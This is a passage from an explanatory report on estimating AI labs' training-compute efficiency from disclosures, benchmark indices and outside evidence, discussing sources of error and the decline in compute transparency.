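The calculation also assumes that a better recipe shifts the line without changing its slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how AI could speed up AI research, makes the same assumption and identifies measurements of efficiency at several scales as the ideal data for checking it. The estimate for Lab A depends on the line staying straight well beyond the last measured point. Lab A used 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 12 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the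 three families, and no one has observed the baseline recipe at that scale.

Comparing two developers directly requires k but no baseline. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly. If the two models are treated as equally capable, OpenAI's recipe is about 5 times as efficient. But GPT-5 scored 2.65 and Grok 4 scored 2.51. Even this small gap of 0.14 corresponds to another factor of 2.3 in compute, which raises the estimate to between 11 and 12 times.

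Newer models have to be compared on Epoch AI's public scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that scores on that scale rise by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or 15 points for ten times the compute. (Converting 0.168 using the two anchor models gives only 4 to 5 points, so the published slopes don't fully agree.) Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169. At 6.5 points per factor of 2.7, that 5-point difference corresponds to about 2.2 times as much effective compute. The scores alone can't show whether Anthropic got that from more chips or from better training methods.

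The scores should all come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI fits all the models together and a model's score can shift when other models' results are added. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave Astra 166 in September, three points less than in November, and a three-point difference corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in effective compute.

Developers make this kind of comparison too. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on a new model, ranks training recipes by what it calls intelligence per compute. It uses a plain average of benchmark scores in place of an index, and assumes that halving the share of wrong answers always multiplies the required compute by the same factor. Going from 80% to 90% would then take the same multiple of compute as going from 90% to 95%. Its developers estimated that factor from openly released models and used it to calculate each recipe's intelligence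 per compute. Their own base model came first, about 8 times ahead of the next best. A developer has an interest in such a result and chooses which benchmarks to average. Still, the exercise shows that the method requires little else once a competitor's compute is known.

### Using the cheapest models as the baseline

Llama is a convenient baseline because its recipe stayed the same across sizes, but it is old. A multiplier of 20 over Llama could mean that Lab A has found a large efficiency gain that other labs lack, or that the whole industry has become more efficient since 2024. To tell which, we can compare Lab A's models with the most efficient models anyone has made.

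The procedure is to sort public models into narrow bands of capability, find the one in each band that took the least training compute, and draw a line through those models. The line shows the least compute known to have reached each level of capability. Suppose the lowest-compute public model near Lab A's score of 2.0 took 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Lab A needed a quarter of that, so its multiplier against the best public practice is 4. The remaining factor of 5 reflects what other developers have also worked out since Llama. The 4 is more useful to a rival because it measures the advantage that Lab A doesn't yet share with anyone whose compute is public.

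If another model has reached the same level, this method needs no estimate of k, no family of models with a common recipe, and no straight-line fit. But the result depends heavily on a few unusual models. The model with the least compute in a band may be there because someone underestimated its compute, or because its developer distilled it from a stronger model. Either problem makes the public frontier look better than it is, and Lab A's advantage look smaller. If Lab A's model is the most capable in the world, its band contains no other model to compare it with.

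Ho and colleagues used a version of this method to measure progress over time. For each band 0.3 units wide, they found the first model to enter it, then tracked later models that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute required fell 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. Bands that mostly overlapped could give very different estimates, such as 300-fold for the band from 1.3 to 1.6 and 10-fold for the band from 1.4 to 1.7. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix as a check on their main result.

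*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this as its main method. Its headline result is that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 60-fold each year, or halves every two months. The median of the individual slopes gives a 16-fold yearly fall. The writer forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Under the original post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called this an overestimate of how fast developers catch up, but added that estimates based on pre-training alone are too low because they ignore distillation and post-training.

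These catch-up figures describe how quickly others can reproduce, with less compute, a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Reproducing a capability is easier than reaching it first, so a frontier developer shouldn't be expected to improve its recipe 60-fold in a year.

### What successive models add

A single disclosure shows how good a developer's recipe was at one moment. With two, outsiders can also estimate how fast it is improving.

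Suppose Lab A releases another model a year later and reports 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as before. The new model scores 2.4, a gain of 0.4. Doubling the compute accounts for 0.168 × log 2, or about 0.12 of the gain. The other 0.28 came from the recipe, and exp(0.28 ÷ 0.168) is about 5.4. Lab A's recipe therefore became 5.4 times as efficient in a year, and its multiplier over the old baseline rose from about 20 to 106. The general formula for the improvement is

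improvement = (F₁ ÷ F₂) × exp((C₂ − C₁) ÷ k)

where the numbers 1 and 2 mark the earlier and the later model.

The baseline's quality, b₀, doesn't appear in this formula, so an outsider can calculate the rate without deciding which public recipe to compare Lab A with. Some errors in the compute figures also cancel out. If Lab A always leaves out the same fraction of its compute, F₁ and F₂ are too low by the same factor and their ratio is still right. But if the first figure covers only pre-training and the second includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, the improvement will look smaller than it was.

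Lab A's rate is easier to interpret next to the industry's. Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year for non-distilled models at the frontier of capability, which means the recipe became about 6 times as efficient each year. For the models with the highest b at each date, which were not always the most capable, their central estimate was 9 times. Lab A, at 5.4, would have stayed well ahead of the old baseline while improving at about the normal pace. A rival could conclude that Lab A's lead came from earlier discoveries and that the lab hadn't recently found anything extraordinary. A result of 50 would have given the rival reason to suspect a new breakthrough or a change in how Lab A counted its compute.

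The same arithmetic splits overall progress between better recipes and more compute. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year. If better recipes contributed 0.3 units, the remaining 0.25 implies that training compute grew roughly 4.5-fold a year.

Estimating a rate of algorithmic progress requires comparing models from the same developer, released some time apart. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used a fifth of the compute, but that gap reflects years of separate work at two companies. Treating it as one month of progress would imply, as Ho and colleagues point out, that algorithms improve by a factor of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million.

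Outsiders already follow each developer's scores over time, but without compute figures it is hard to say what drives them. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the Epoch index by company in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If Anthropic had reported comparable compute figures for its models before and after the change, outsiders could have calculated how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from a better training recipe.

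## How far the estimate can be wrong

Lab A's multiplier of 20 came from dividing a gap of 0.5 index units by a slope of 0.168 and taking the exponential, so a modest error in the gap or the slope becomes a large error in the multiplier. An error in the reported compute has a smaller effect. If Lab A's figure is 10% too high, the multiplier comes out about 9% too low. The serious errors have other sources, and most of them make a developer look more efficient than it is.

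### The slope of the baseline

A steeper baseline means that extra compute buys more capability. The baseline recipe would then need less of it to catch up with Lab A, and the multiplier would be smaller. The average slope of 0.168 conceals a wide spread among the three Llama generations behind it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports how the choice of generation changes its estimate of the whole field's yearly gain in efficiency, and the same slopes can be applied to Lab A:

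| Generation | Slope k | Lab A's multiplier | Field's yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 16 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 12 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 64 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because it is far above earlier estimates, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. Excluding it would remove the newest of the three generations and the only model that used about as much compute as Lab A did. When the researchers put distilled models back into the data, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family gave a slope of 0.15, which would put Lab A at 28.

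This matters more when the gap is larger. If Lab A were only 0.1 units above the baseline, slopes of 0.20 and 0.12 would give multipliers of 1.6 and 2.3, and a rival would draw much the same conclusion from either. With a gap of 1.0, the same slopes would give multipliers of about 150 and 4,200. The estimate is therefore least reliable when a developer appears furthest above the baseline, and using a baseline close to the developer's own level avoids much of the problem.

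### Gains that grow with compute

The calculation for Lab A also assumes that a better recipe's line is parallel to the baseline's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the main experimental evidence against this assumption. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained three kinds of small language model: an LSTM of a type available in 2012, a modern Transformer, and a "retro" Transformer with four components replaced by older versions. All three were trained on the same web text, and the largest model had only 29 million parameters. The researchers tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) separately for each design, so that none would do worse merely because of poor settings. They then fitted a curve to each design's best results at each amount of compute.

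The two Transformers' curves were almost parallel, but the LSTM's was flatter, so its disadvantage grew with scale. These experiments produced the 6.3-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and the 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP reported in Epoch AI's newsletter. A revised version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29. With either pair of figures, the gap grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 for each tenfold increase in compute.

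If that continued up to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain would exceed 20,000 times, as Anson Ho points out in his newsletter post. But the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so this extends the trend a million times beyond the data. The revised paper extends it only to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total gain of 3,360 times. It also reports that changing the difference between the two curves' exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still have to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. Without that condition, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported, but its size at the scale of frontier models is close to unknown.

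The pattern also has more than one possible explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and looked for such algorithms. With fixed compute, they might have found others that make better use of small runs. Ho adds that models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

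Lab A's multiplier of 20 therefore applies at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and may be smaller for anyone using the same recipe with less compute. A rising multiplier can also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year and never changes the recipe. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 times when measured against Transformers without experts. An outsider using the LSTM baseline would report steady progress even though the developer had discovered nothing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats findings like these as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

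In the same experiments, the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a combined gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times. A rival that divided Lab A's multiplier by the published gain of every technique it already knew would therefore divide by too much and underestimate the gain from Lab A's secret techniques.

### Teachers and synthetic data

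A distilled model looks efficient because the usual compute count covers only its own training. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point out in a joint post that training the teacher and producing the outputs the student learns from also take compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Anyone who knew only DistilBERT's own compute would have credited its developers with an efficiency multiplier of roughly 30.

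Suppose Lab A trained its model on the outputs of an unreleased teacher model that had taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, ten times as much as its own. Adding all of the teacher's compute to the total would cut the multiplier from 20 to 1.8. That is harsh, since one teacher can serve many students, but counting none of it is at least as misleading. Lab A would still have an advantage, though not an algorithmic one, because a rival without such a teacher couldn't copy the result with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

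Synthetic data raises the same problem. Generating it for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and phi-4's total excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o. The joint post also mentions reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Building one can involve generating millions of responses, and the usual count leaves out that compute too.

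Outsiders can't always exclude distilled models, because developers often don't say which ones they are. Ho and colleagues think it possible that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Including distilled models changed their estimate of the field's yearly gain only from 6 times to 5. A few misleading models can have little effect on an average over many, but the multiplier for a single developer could be wrong by a factor of ten or more if that developer relied on a large, undisclosed teacher model.

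### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

A calculation from parameters and pre-training tokens misses reinforcement learning. For Reflection's Beam, that could make the multiplier about three times too high.

Even a complete count of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses during the benchmark test, when a reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it answers. The joint post compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made, according to the post, by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of the improvement came from the training and some from the longer thinking, and an outsider can't tell from the scores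 how much came from each.

This affects Lab A because the Llama models used as its baseline don't reason at length. In the newsletter post, Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on benchmarks like these two as they would have from 10 times the pre-training compute. If Lab A's model is a reasoning model and gained as much, a factor of 10 out of its 20 comes from an approach its competitors also use, which leaves a factor of 2 for everything else.

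The estimate can also be too low. If testers limit how long Lab A's model may think, or deny it tools that competing models had, it will score below its real capability, which lowers the lab's estimated multiplier. A fair comparison requires similar test conditions for every model, which benchmark results from different sources often lack.

### Training for the test

A developer can raise its scores by training on material that closely resembles the benchmarks, without making the model much better at anything else. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating every model's capability twice, once from recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score and once from recent benchmarks on which none had. A published score suggests that developers cared about the benchmark.

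Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks developers had reported than on the others. The difference is not statistically significant, since random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences about as large. It is also small next to the 0.55 units that frontier models gain in a year. But at a slope of 0.168, an error of 0.12 doubles the multiplier. The test is too weak to rule out a bias that would greatly change the estimate, and one laboratory's bias could be well above the average.

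The choice of benchmark affects the estimate even when nobody games the benchmarks. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much more efficient the whole field became between early 2023 and late 2024. Their estimate was 7.5 times using MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 11 times using MATH Level 5.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from several thousand models to estimate the score that the better ones reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, curves fitted to older models still described newer ones well, which suggests that better training recipes had done little to raise that score. In mathematical reasoning, the score kept rising. A developer that concentrates on mathematics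 will therefore look more efficient on an index with many mathematics benchmarks than on one with few.

### Better data or better algorithms

The multiplier covers the whole training recipe, so better data doesn't bias it, but it doesn't measure algorithmic improvements alone. Ho illustrates this with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, the later model's recipe would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

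Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the improvement. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge acknowledges that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, partly through reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning could help only once models were good enough to earn some reward.

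In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one openly published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching model recipes between the same years improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is well short of the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

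The balance may be different in large models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless material. They also think that many architectural improvements helped mainly by keeping very large runs stable, which a run of 10^19 FLOP can't show. They tested only public text, so their experiment leaves out synthetic data and material companies buy from human experts.

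*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) provides a rougher check, by a writer who admits to having no experience of training language models. Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. As a guess, the paper splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the software to the chips and 8 for data. If that is right, an efficiency multiplier counted in FLOP would include only the factors for learning algorithms and data, and would come to 40.

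### Published rates of progress

Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of how quickly the field as a whole improves differ by an order of magnitude. The most often quoted estimate, a threefold improvement each year, comes from a 2024 study led by Ho. It covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

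| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Known pre-training techniques, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1 times | not given as a yearly rate |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and text, 2019–2025, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
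| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Released models at the frontier of capability | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 times | depends on averaging |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Ho's best guess in 2026, all training included | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The experiments with small models leave out reinforcement learning and any gain that appears only at large scale, so their low rates are unsurprising. MIRI's figures describe catching up to the leader, which is easier because followers can often learn from the leader's outputs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

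The gap between 16 and 60 comes from the method of averaging. MIRI's writer fitted a separate trend for each level of capability, and the yearly gains ranged from about 2 times to about 30,000 times. The 16 is the median of these gains. The 60 is their geometric mean, weighted by the writer's judgement, and a few very steep trends raise it.

One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Many people believe their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for unremarkable algorithms. If a trend starts from a wasteful model, the next ordinary one looks like a breakthrough. The writer repeated the calculation without either model, and the weighted average fell from 57 (the unrounded figure behind the 60) to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought it significant that removing two models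 had moved the average so much. The median is more reliable than the average, though neither is very precise.

The older 3-times figure also has problems. Ho's model assumed that all developers had equally good recipes at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as 9 times slower.

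Statements from inside companies aren't easy to interpret either. Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that he may have counted some of the improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring it back to 60%, they may call that a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an estimate that already counts the additional chips as extra compute would then count the same gain twice.

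Ho's estimate of 10 times a year is a personal judgement, and he says it might change from day to day. A simple comparison gives it some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, which implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. That comparison leaves out reasoning models, so a higher overall rate is plausible.

### A field's rate and a laboratory's multiplier

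Lab A's multiplier measures its distance from one baseline on one date. To interpret it, a rival needs the field's yearly rate of improvement, which shows how quickly the baseline goes out of date. If the field improves sixfold each year, an average laboratory will show a multiplier of 20 over a baseline that is 20 months old. With tenfold yearly improvement, the baseline need be only 16 months old, and with threefold, almost three years old. A multiplier of 20 could therefore mean that Lab A is well ahead or slightly behind, depending on which published rate the rival believes.

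Mertens and colleagues separate the field's progress from the differences between developers by relating the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to training compute, release period and developer. They attribute whatever those three factors don't explain to the individual model. Efficiency across the field improved 7.5-fold over the period studied, or about 3.5-fold a year. The differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times.

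Taken literally, the estimates mean that Microsoft was 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek, which few people in the industry would accept. A more likely explanation is that many of Microsoft's models were small phi models trained on synthetic data from stronger models. Mertens and colleagues include teacher models and high-quality datasets in a developer's "secret sauce", so the result isn't wrong by their definition. But a rival that took the 60.5 figure as evidence of secret algorithms would be looking for algorithms that may not exist.

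Models from the same developer also differed widely. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Only a moderate difference in scores is needed to produce that ratio. In the fit, two models with equal compute would be 41 times apart in efficiency if one scored 50% and the other 78%. Specialisation or a different approach to fine-tuning could produce such a gap in scores, so a multiplier from a single model is weak evidence about its developer.

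### Comparing two models from the same laboratory

When an outsider compares Lab A's first model with the one it released a year later, a constant bias in the scores cancels out. So do the baseline's quality and any constant fraction of uncounted compute. If training aimed at benchmarks adds 0.12 to both models' figures, the difference between them is still 0.4. A long-standing advantage in data also cancels out, so only data improvements made since the first model count towards the rate.

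An error in the slope, k, doesn't cancel out. With k at 0.168, Lab A's recipe became 5.4 times as efficient in a year. With k at 0.20 the figure is 3.7 times, and with k at 0.12 it is 14 times. A rival might call 3.7 slower than the industry's usual pace and 14 a breakthrough.

The estimate also still depends on scale. Suppose Lab A's recipe has a slope of 0.20, but outsiders assume 0.168. If Lab A then trains a second model with the same recipe and ten times the compute, outsiders will calculate an efficiency improvement of about 1.6 times that never happened. With only twice the compute, the false improvement is about 1.14 times, so the comparison works best between models trained with similar amounts of compute.

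Changes in practice are harder to correct for. If only the second model reasons before answering, that reasoning may account for most of the apparent improvement. A new teacher model has a similar effect. The spread that Mertens and colleagues found within companies is also a reason not to compare a flagship with a small, specialised model. Outsiders get the cleanest comparison from a developer that releases the same kind of model each year and always counts its compute by the same rule, even if that rule leaves a lot out.

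## What outsiders can estimate without a disclosure

In the calculations for Lab A, rivals used a compute figure that the lab had reported. In practice they would have had their own estimate beforehand. They learn a great deal from the report if that estimate was only good to within a factor of ten, but almost nothing if it was already good to within 10%.

### How laboratories stopped publishing compute

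DeepMind published Chinchilla's size, training text and compute in 2022, but OpenAI published none of these when it released GPT-4 a year later. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with human feedback, and gives no further details of its data, hardware or methods. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more details with some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

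OpenAI did print graphs with training compute on the horizontal axis. It had trained a series of smaller models with GPT-4's methods and fitted the curve

loss = a × compute^b + c

where c is the loss that remains however much compute the developer adds. From models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. But OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Readers can see how fast the models improve as compute grows, but they can't tell where the curve lies relative to anyone else's, and the efficiency multiplier depends on that. A single absolute figure for GPT-4 would put numbers on the whole axis and disclose the compute of every smaller model as well.

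Other developers have since become just as secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, perhaps partly because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made some of the old ones stricter. But some companies did disclose less, such as the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which reported a total of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and no total in 2025.

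Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, stated the compute of their final training run. The average company scored 26% on the nine indicators that concern compute, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their investment in compute as a core competitive advantage. The two that disclosed everything work on a much smaller scale than the leading laboratories. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including only $2 million for the final pre-training run.

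The index measures what companies state, but outsiders can often calculate what they don't. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got no credit for their compute totals, but all three had released their models' weights and disclosed how much data they used, which is enough to calculate pre-training compute with the parameters-and-tokens formula. Counting these three, pre-training compute was public or easy to calculate for five of the 13 companies.

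Outsiders can't make this estimate for the strongest closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. Stanford HAI also warns that comparisons between American and Chinese training compute have become hard to substantiate because American developers don't report theirs.

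### Estimating an undisclosed run

Stanford HAI takes its compute figures from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It called nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. None of the nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI credited only one total, for a model called Inflection-2, to a direct statement by the developer, and pieced together the others from whatever was available:

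| Main evidence | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| Chips, training time and company statements | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Chips and training time | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Training cost and the rental price of chips | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
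| A remark about cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Benchmark scores | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Comparison with related models | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

A company's attitude to transparency is a poor guide to how much outsiders know. xAI tied for last place in the transparency index, but it and its owner, Elon Musk, had disclosed enough about the company's chips and training times for Epoch AI to estimate Grok 3's compute with some confidence. Mistral earned no points for compute. Epoch AI still estimated Mistral Large's compute from the model's known training cost and a cloud provider's prices.

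Outsiders can also use a developer's vague remarks about cost to estimate training compute. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converted into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, so an efficiency multiplier estimated with no other information would be uncertain by the same factor. Errors in the benchmark scores or the baseline's slope would add to that uncertainty.

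When Epoch AI has too little information about a training run, it estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Because algorithms improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.

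That is reasonable accuracy for checking a legal threshold, but the method cannot measure efficiency, because it assumes that the unknown model's developer is about as efficient as the developers of the reference models. A rival wants to find out whether that is true. For Lab A, with the old Llama baseline, the method would return the effective compute of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the multiplier would be 1, as it would for any laboratory.

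The largest error in Epoch AI's published checks was for DeepSeek-V2, where the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 10^24. DeepSeek used less than a quarter of the compute estimated from the model's scores, and much of the apparent error may reflect DeepSeek's efficiency. If DeepSeek had kept its compute secret, outsiders would have overestimated it and missed that efficiency advantage.

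Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models because these models do extra computation while answering, which changes the relation between training compute and scores. It graded o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as speculative and gave no figure for any of them. Since the leading models are now reasoning models, outsiders have to rely on physical and financial evidence.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how far such evidence can go. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, together with another group's estimate, to work out how many chips OpenAI had available. It concluded that training probably ran from May to September 2024 and gave these ranges, from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

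- 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips
- 90 to 165 days
- $1.50 to $3 for each chip-hour

At 35% utilisation, close to what DeepSeek achieved, the estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP with the low values for chips and days to 5.0 × 10^26 with the high values. Combining extremes exaggerates the spread somewhat, but the true utilisation is also unknown, so a factor of four or five is a fair summary. The corresponding cost is between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

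In its list of large models, Epoch AI gave GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it derived from benchmark scores. If the chip-based range is right, OpenAI used roughly 2 to 8 times as much compute as the reference models would have needed for the same scores. An outsider can therefore get a crude efficiency estimate without any disclosure, provided that one of the two compute estimates doesn't depend on benchmarks. Here the result suggests low algorithmic efficiency, but it may be unfair to OpenAI, which advertised the model's natural conversation and broad knowledge, qualities the index may undervalue. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks".

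Prices offer another clue to a model's size. According to Kahn, OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, which suggests a much larger model. Outside experts guessed that it had 4 or 5 trillion parameters, though OpenAI never gave a number. But prices also reflect profit margins and the chip shortage Altman mentioned at the launch, so they are weak evidence of size. Estimating compute also requires knowing the amount of training text.

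Total spending is easier to find out but is a weaker guide to the compute used in any one run. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that would buy about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the top of the range for GPT-4.5. Most of the money went to other work, largely experiments and models OpenAI never released. By these figures, GPT-4.5's final run took between 3% and 24% of the year's budget.

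Outsiders know even less about GPT-5's training compute but are fairly confident that it was lower than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases this conclusion mainly on the choices OpenAI faced. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and still reach the same performance, so it might spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million while still spending $2 million on post-training. Applying those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon, so it probably did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

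The dollar amounts are only illustrations. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's real cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million it gave for xAI's Grok 4. It also noted that, counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and training rose from $5 billion to $9 billion.

Outsiders can draw a conclusion about efficiency from knowing only which of two models used more compute. On Ho and colleagues' index, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. If OpenAI had used equal compute for both, the difference of 0.56 would mean that its recipe had become about 28 times as efficient. Since it probably used less for GPT-5, the improvement was probably larger. The estimate also depends on the slope relating score to compute, which is uncertain. A slope of 0.20 would change the 28 to 16,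 and a slope of 0.12 would change it to 106. Much of the gain came from reasoning, which competitors were already using. An exact compute figure for GPT-5 would have changed the estimate by only a small factor, less than the uncertainty from the slope.

### The newest models

For the strongest models of late 2026, outside estimates are much weaker. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, although xAI had released the model a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the largest run to about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. But a leading model can be far below the trend. GPT-5 used about 10^26 FLOP, roughly a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

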